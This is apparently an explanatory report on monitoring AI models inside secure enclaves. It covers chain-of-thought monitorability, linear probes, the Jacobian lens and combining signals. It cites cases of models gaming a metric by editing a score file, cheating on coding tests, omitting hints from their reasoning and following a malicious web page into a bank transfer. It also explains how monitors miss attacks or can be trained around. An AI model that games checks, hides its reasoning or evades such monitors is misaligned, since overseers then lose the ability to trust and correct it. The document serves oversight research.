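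*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses conditions that are rare in tests but common in use, such as snow for a self-driving car tested mostly in good weather. Suppose a condition occurs in 1 in 10,000 test cases but in a fifth of real ones, and always causes harm. After 1,000 random tests, any estimate of the harm rate will be off by at least 4.5 percentage points on average, either for this model or for a safe one. A live monitor avoids this problem because it encounters the condition as often as users do. More data therefore helps with conditions that arise naturally, but it may not help if someone has built a secret trigger into the model. Srivastava proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some triggers are practically impossible to find through black-box tests, so access to the model's internals is more promising.

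A language model can also consider an option that it never mentions. Suppose a manager asks the bank's assistant to cut storage costs. The model considers deleting the backups, rejects the idea and recommends cheaper disks. A model that never thought of deleting anything could write the same reply. The difference matters if a slightly different request would lead the first model to delete the backups. Repeating the request on a copy of the model can expose the hidden option if the model's choice varies between runs. If the model proposes deletion in 3% of its replies, 100 repeats give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the model rejects deletion every time, only internal access could reveal that the model had considered it.

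A user can spread harm over many requests that each look harmless. A fraudster might apply for ten loans of $5,000 under different names, because staff would review a single application for $50,000. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026), which studies AI agents acting on someone's behalf, proves that an agent's behaviour can drift ever further from what was approved while still passing every individual check.

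Linking requests can greatly raise the estimated chance of fraud. Suppose fraud is behind 1 in 10,000 applications or linked groups, and the details of each application are twice as likely if it is fraudulent. A single application then has a 0.02% chance of being fraudulent. If ten linked applications each provide independent evidence, together they multiply the odds of fraud by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and the chance rises to about 9%. The bank needs other data to link them, such as a shared phone number. An egress policy may forbid exporting that number, but the monitor can compare numbers inside the enclave and export only an alarm. Internal access to the loan model wouldn't help, because the model handles each application separately and keeps no record of the other nine.

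Finally, a model can act through tools or memory outside the enclave. Suppose the bank's AI agent asks an outside program to archive old files. The monitor records the command and the program's reply, "done", but not that the program also deleted files the regulator needs. The model's activations wouldn't show this either, because the deletion happened on another machine. To detect it, the bank needs the storage system's log, matched to the agent's command by request number.

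Outside memory can change later decisions too. Suppose the bank's agent saves a note on Monday that returning customers don't need an identity check, then reads the note on Friday and skips one. If the monitor records customers' requests but not the notes loaded with them, its records will show identical requests treated differently, with no explanation. The bank can fix this without looking inside the model by recording all text that enters it. Hashing each note when the agent saves it would also let the bank check whether someone had edited the note before the agent read it.

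## What reasoning text and internal activations add

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its final answer. Both this text and the model's activations can contain information, missing from the answer, about how the model reached it. Whether a monitor can read either depends on who controls the weights and the software inside the enclave.

### Who has access

If the developer has published the weights, the bank can run them in its own enclave with its own software. It can then record the whole chain of thought and any activations it wants, as long as the link can carry the data and the recording doesn't change the rounding. It can also study a copy of the model on an ordinary computer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) comes with public code for one way of reading activations and a demonstration on open-weight models.

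If the model owner keeps the weights encrypted, the bank sees only what the owner's software releases. Reasoning text is easy to record because it consists of ordinary tokens, but the owner may refuse to export it because a competitor could use it to train a rival model. Activations are even more sensitive because the model computes them directly from the secret weights. An auditor could instead send labelled examples into the enclave, train a small classifier on the activations there and receive only its scores. The auditor could then keep the examples secret, and the owner wouldn't have to release any activations.

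Some providers return only a summary of the reasoning, so a monitor at the customer's gateway can't tell what was omitted. The provider still has the full text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, for example, lists monitoring of full chains of thought among the company's internal protections. An enclave could add a hash of the full reasoning to each signed record, so that an auditor could later check the original against it.

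Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warn that if users can read a model's reasoning, developers may come under pressure to train it to look safe, which would make it less useful as evidence. A monitor inside an enclave could reduce this pressure by reading the reasoning without showing it to users.

### Why hard tasks leave a written trace

Nearly all leading language models use a design called the Transformer. Korbak and colleagues, a group of 41 researchers from AI companies, universities and safety organisations, argue that this design forces some reasoning into the text:

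1. A Transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, always in the same direction.
2. While it processes one token, it can use activations from earlier tokens, but no result from a later layer can go back to an earlier one.
3. The only way to send a late result back to the first layer is to write a token and read it again.
4. A long enough chain of steps, each depending on the last, therefore has to pass through the text.

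Suppose a task needs 500 such steps, and the 80-layer example model can do one per layer. It can do 80 steps before it has to write a token, so the calculation must pass through at least six tokens. Six tokens wouldn't explain much to a reader. The text must therefore contain some information the model uses, but it need not be a full account of the calculation.

A person also has to be able to understand the text. Korbak and colleagues expect this by default, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words in the usual way. They say a model needs to write out its reasoning on hard tasks and tends to do so on easier ones. That tendency has already helped researchers catch misbehaviour. In one kind of example they give, a model fooled by a malicious web page writes "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A monitor that read only the bank transfer would have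 much less evidence that something was wrong.

The argument has two limits. A model could write harmless-looking reasoning for part of a task and do the harmful reasoning in its activations. Some harmful actions also don't need much reasoning; deleting the bank's backups, for example, may take one command.

The argument also depends on the Transformer's fixed depth. GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, which send a token through some of the same layers more than once (Fortune, 2026). If the example model went through all 80 layers four times, it could do 320 steps before writing anything. The experts Fortune spoke to worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of the reasoning. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, his co-author on *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, to lead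 work on an industry standard.

Training can also make the reasoning text less useful for monitoring. Developers usually reward a reasoning model for correct final answers, regardless of what it wrote before them. Korbak and colleagues warn that extensive training of this kind could make the text drift from readable English. Rewarding the reasoning itself, such as for being short or inoffensive, could make it a less faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

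### What the text leaves out

Researchers can measure omissions by planting a cause for a model's answer and checking whether the model mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) did this by putting misleading hints in prompts to 12 open-weight reasoning models. In 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer, the study checked both the reasoning and the answer for an acknowledgement of the hint.

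| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.3% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

A monitor that read only the answers would have found an acknowledgement in about 33% of these cases, and one that read the reasoning in about 88%. The rates varied widely, and for some combinations of model and hint, more than 90% of cases had an acknowledgement only in the reasoning. A customer who gets a summary of the reasoning loses this advantage if the summary leaves out the hint.

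The 11.8% is a poor estimate of how often a monitor would miss real misbehaviour. The researchers planted the hints, so they knew what to look for, and the models had no particular reason to hide them. An unknown cause, or one the model had learned to conceal, would probably be harder to find.

Reasoning can also be misleading without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports solutions in which a model took a clearly illogical step without admitting it. The researchers then asked the same model, in a separate session, to check its work. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified an illogical step in all 13 of its solutions where a person had confirmed an error. The study concludes that the strongest models are aware of such errors. But Claude also flagged 40 of its other 56 solutions. If it had flagged solutions at random at that rate, it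 would still have caught all 13 about 1% of the time, so the result is suggestive but weaker than it first appears.

In 2025, OpenAI measured how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning. A summary by the marketing company Winsome Marketing reports that the study used 13 evaluations and found leading models fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly so. Monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions, and they generally did better when the reasoning was longer. The effect of length fits the argument that models put more of their reasoning into text on hard tasks.

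The results for one generation of models may not hold for the next. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI described the decrease as substantial in the model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. It says the concern comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It also concludes that developers need ways to audit models other than reading their reasoning.

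A monitor therefore has to be retested with each new model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a simple check with two scores. Legibility is how easily a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is how much of the reasoning needed for the answer is in the text. Any capable language model can assign both scores from a standard prompt. In an enclave, a second model could do this and export only the daily averages, which would show a decline without revealing any conversations. High scores wouldn't prove that the text shows how the model reached its answer, because the model could write a clear and complete argument that it didn't use.

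### How a probe works

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes to find out what information each layer of a network holds. They trained the probes separately from the network so that the training wouldn't alter it.

The simplest probe for a yes-or-no question multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. If $h$ is the list of activations from one layer, $w$ the probe's weights and $b$ a constant, the score is

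$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the probe looks for requests for help with a cyberattack. Its weights are $w = (1.5, -1)$ and its constant is $b = -1$. If a request produces the activations $h = (2, 1)$, the total is

$$1.5 \times 2 - 1 \times 1 - 1 = 1$$

and the score is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. Another request with $h = (0.5, 2)$ has a total of −2.25 and a score of about 0.10. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the probe would flag the first request but not the second.

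To find $w$ and $b$, the developer runs many labelled requests through the model and saves the activations. Let $y$ be 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless request. After comparing the score with the label, the training program changes the probe slightly:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta(s-y)h, \qquad b \leftarrow b - \eta(s-y)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. If the first request was an attack, its score of 0.73 was too low by 0.27. With $\eta = 0.1$, the weights become about $(1.55, -0.97)$ and the constant −0.97, which raises the score to 0.76. The program repeats this over all the examples until the scores stop improving. The language model's own weights don't change.

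Training a linear probe can't get stuck in a suboptimal solution, so two parties who train one on the same examples should get nearly the same result. This makes it easier for an auditor to check a model owner's work.

### Probes on real traffic

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect when users ask Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because a request to attack a system can look much like a request to defend one. The team trained the probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them under other conditions.

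The table compares two of their probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which they instructed to classify each prompt. The first column gives the share of ordinary short prompts that each method wrongly flagged, and the other columns give the share of attacks it missed.

| Method | False alarms | Missed: short prompts | Missed: long prompts | Missed: conversations | Missed: disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
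| Simple linear probe | 1.05% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 47.56% |
| Improved probe | 0.7% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 20.65% |

The simple probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt because it averaged its scores over all the tokens. Suppose 100 tokens of an attack each score 5 and ordinary tokens each score −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 2 and the probe flags the attack. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, close to the length of those in the test, the average is −0.999 and the probe misses it.

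The improved probe instead averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Using the highest value can cause the opposite problem, false alarms, because a prompt with a million tokens offers many chances for a few of them to look suspicious. A version that used the highest single-token value missed no long attacks but wrongly flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts, compared with 1.23% for the improved probe. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

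No method did best under every condition. A bank that tested a probe only on short prompts could deploy one that missed nearly everything in long documents, and the probe's alert rate would look normal.

Probes cost much less to run than a second language model because they use activations the monitored model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of the improved probe at less than one ten-thousandth that of the language models they compared it with. They also tested a cascade in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Their overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a developer who weighs these errors differently might choose another method.

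In the example chat service, which sends 172,800 replies a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.7% would mean about 1,200 false alerts a day. A probe with that rate is more useful for choosing what to examine next than for alerting staff directly.

Anthropic has used a probe in this way. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its probe reads activations from every layer and updates its score as the model writes each token. It keeps a running average so that one odd token doesn't cause an alarm:

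$$E_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)E_{t-1}$$

Here $z_t$ is the probe's total for token $t$ and $\alpha$ controls how quickly the average reacts. The software has to store only one number between tokens, so the method needs almost no extra memory in an enclave.

Training such a probe is harder because each label covers a whole conversation. A dangerous conversation may begin with a harmless question, and a simple training method would teach the probe to score that question as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight to the points where the probe's harm scores were highest. The probe could then give the opening a low score without a penalty, while a high score anywhere in a harmless conversation incurred a large one.

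They estimate that a probe on all layers of one medium-sized model needs 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model. For the 80-layer example model, the same formula gives 1.3 million operations per token, or about 0.001% of what the model itself needs. Although the probe adds almost no computation, changing the inference software to reach the activations may take significant work.

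Anthropic tested the system for a month from 1 December 2025 in a shadow deployment on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, so it presumably acted as a passive monitor. The probe passed 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05%. For the example service, that would mean about 9,500 classifier checks and 86 flags a day. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the flags were correct.

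Both systems screen mainly for dangerous requests or replies, which a classifier can often recognise from the text alone. A probe's main advantages here are that it needs little compute and that only a score has to leave the enclave. The experiments don't show that a probe can detect a model's hidden reasons.

A probe's score also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe found. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying neural networks, stresses that high accuracy shows only that the activations contain information about a property. Suppose a probe can tell from the activations whether a loan applicant lives in the north of the city. The postcode was part of the input, so the probe could succeed even if the model ignores location when it makes the decision. To find out whether the model uses location, the auditor still needs a planned test,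 which could change the activations that represent it instead of the postcode.

### Words a model could say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method developed at Anthropic that, unlike a probe, doesn't need labelled examples of what it is meant to find. For each word or word fragment in the vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to write it, now or later.

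To build the lens, they calculated how a tiny change in one layer's activations, $h_\ell$, affects the activations in the final layer. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers, $J_\ell$. The lens then applies the model's usual last step, a table $W_U$ that turns final activations into a score for each token:

$$\text{scores} = W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

Here "norm" is a standard rescaling. The tokens with the highest scores form a short, readable list of words. Averaging separates what the model is generally ready to output from what it happens to output in one context.

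In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and it answered 8. The word "spider" was in neither the prompt nor the reply, but it appeared on the lens's list partway through the calculation. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. This change is stronger evidence than a probe's score because it shows that the model used the pattern to reach its answer.

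The lens has also revealed signs of misbehaviour. In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. As it typed the false values, "manipulation" appeared on the list. Another experiment compared a normal model with versions that had learned to cheat at programming tasks. It used 40 ordinary programming requests, many of which gave the models no test to cheat on. At the start of the reply, words such as "fake" and "secretly" were common on the cheating models' lists and almost absent from the normal model's.

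The warning appeared before the model had done anything wrong, which is promising for finding hidden triggers. But the researchers knew how these models had been trained and used that knowledge to choose which words to count. The signal also appeared only on programming prompts.

The lens leaves most of the activations unread. In the middle layers, about 25 of these word patterns are typically active at once, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, points out that several words often describe one idea, so fewer separate ideas are active, perhaps about six. In the first third of the layers, the lens shows little that makes sense.

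Claude often does routine work without using these patterns. Given a passage in Spanish, it could normally name the language and continue the text. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", Claude named the language as French but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the most active word patterns reduced multi-step reasoning to almost nothing but barely affected simple classification. The lens could therefore miss a harmful habit that had become routine.

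The lens also has trouble with ideas that take more than one token to express, and it doesn't show how words relate to each other. For the assistant that considered deleting the bank's backups, the lens might list "delete" and "backup" whether the assistant planned the deletion, rejected it or was warning against it.

Gurnee and colleagues say they are not claiming that monitoring these patterns is enough to detect every harmful plan. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. In the commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model, but other researchers still need to test how well the method works as a monitor.

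### The bank and the chat service

None of this adds much for the bank's loan model, which produces no reasoning text and lacks the vocabulary the lens needs. If the model is a neural network, the bank could train a probe on its activations. But the model uses only a few dozen features, so the bank can find out what affects the score more directly by changing them one at a time.

The situation is different if the bank uses a language model to read applications. Suppose the model has learned to treat a missed payment as a good sign. That rule might appear in the chain of thought, where an officer would see at once that it was wrong. A probe could show that the model had registered the missed payment, but not that it counted in the applicant's favour. If the decision had become simple classification, the lens might show nothing.

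For the chat service, reasoning text is the best way to find an option that the model considered and rejected, because it can include the reason for the rejection. The lens can help when the text omits the option. Probes take the least compute to check every reply for a known danger. The lens and probes may also detect signs of a secret trigger that ordinary replies don't reveal, but only if the trigger leaves a trace in the activations that someone recognises.

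Reasoning text and internal activations help little against harm that a user spreads over many accounts, or against a tool that deletes files on another machine. At most, the reasoning text may mention a saved note that led an agent to skip an identity check, which gives investigators a reason to look for the note.

These signals can expose private information too. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a message from a user who had taken 8,000 mg of a painkiller. "Dangerous" and "WARNING" appeared on the lens's list while the model was still reading. Such a list would help a safety team but also reveal something about the user's health. The egress policy could limit the monitor to reporting whether any word from an agreed list appeared, which is one bit per reply.

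### Combining signals

The main objection to probes is that each one detects only what somebody trained it to detect. A probe for cyberattacks won't detect biased loan advice, even if it is trained on more examples of cyberattacks. Reading the model's reasoning is more flexible, but the model can leave things out of it.

Combining the two can help if they fail in different cases. Suppose a monitor that reads the reasoning catches 80% of harmful replies and a probe catches 70%. If their misses are independent, both miss only

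$$0.2 \times 0.3 = 6\%$$

If the probe misses every reply that the other monitor misses, adding it gains nothing and 20% still get through.

Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence of independence when they compared a probe with two separate classifiers on attempts to get dangerous information from a model. The probe's scores agreed less with the larger classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's did, even though all three were trained on similar data. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also let fewer attacks through than combining the two classifiers. This supports using different kinds of signal, but the study covered dangerous requests, and a model trying to hide something might defeat several signals at once.

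More signals can also mean more false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and the developer investigates whenever either one flags a reply, the chat service will have about 3,400 false alerts a day. If the developer investigates only when both do, there will be about 17, but the pair will catch just 56% of harmful replies. Cunningham and colleagues compromised by using a weighted average, in which a strong signal from one classifier can make up for a weak one from the other.

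A probe also loses its value if the developer trains the model to avoid setting it off. The auditor could notice this by using a second probe that is kept out of training and whose results only the auditor sees.

The lens partly answers the objection, because nobody has to choose a question before looking at the list. But at 25 words per token, it would produce 25,000 words a second for a single layer of the example model. Staff can't read that many, so they would have to choose in advance which words should raise an alarm, and could again miss a problem they hadn't thought of. Reading the full lists for a small random sample of replies could help them find new words to watch for.
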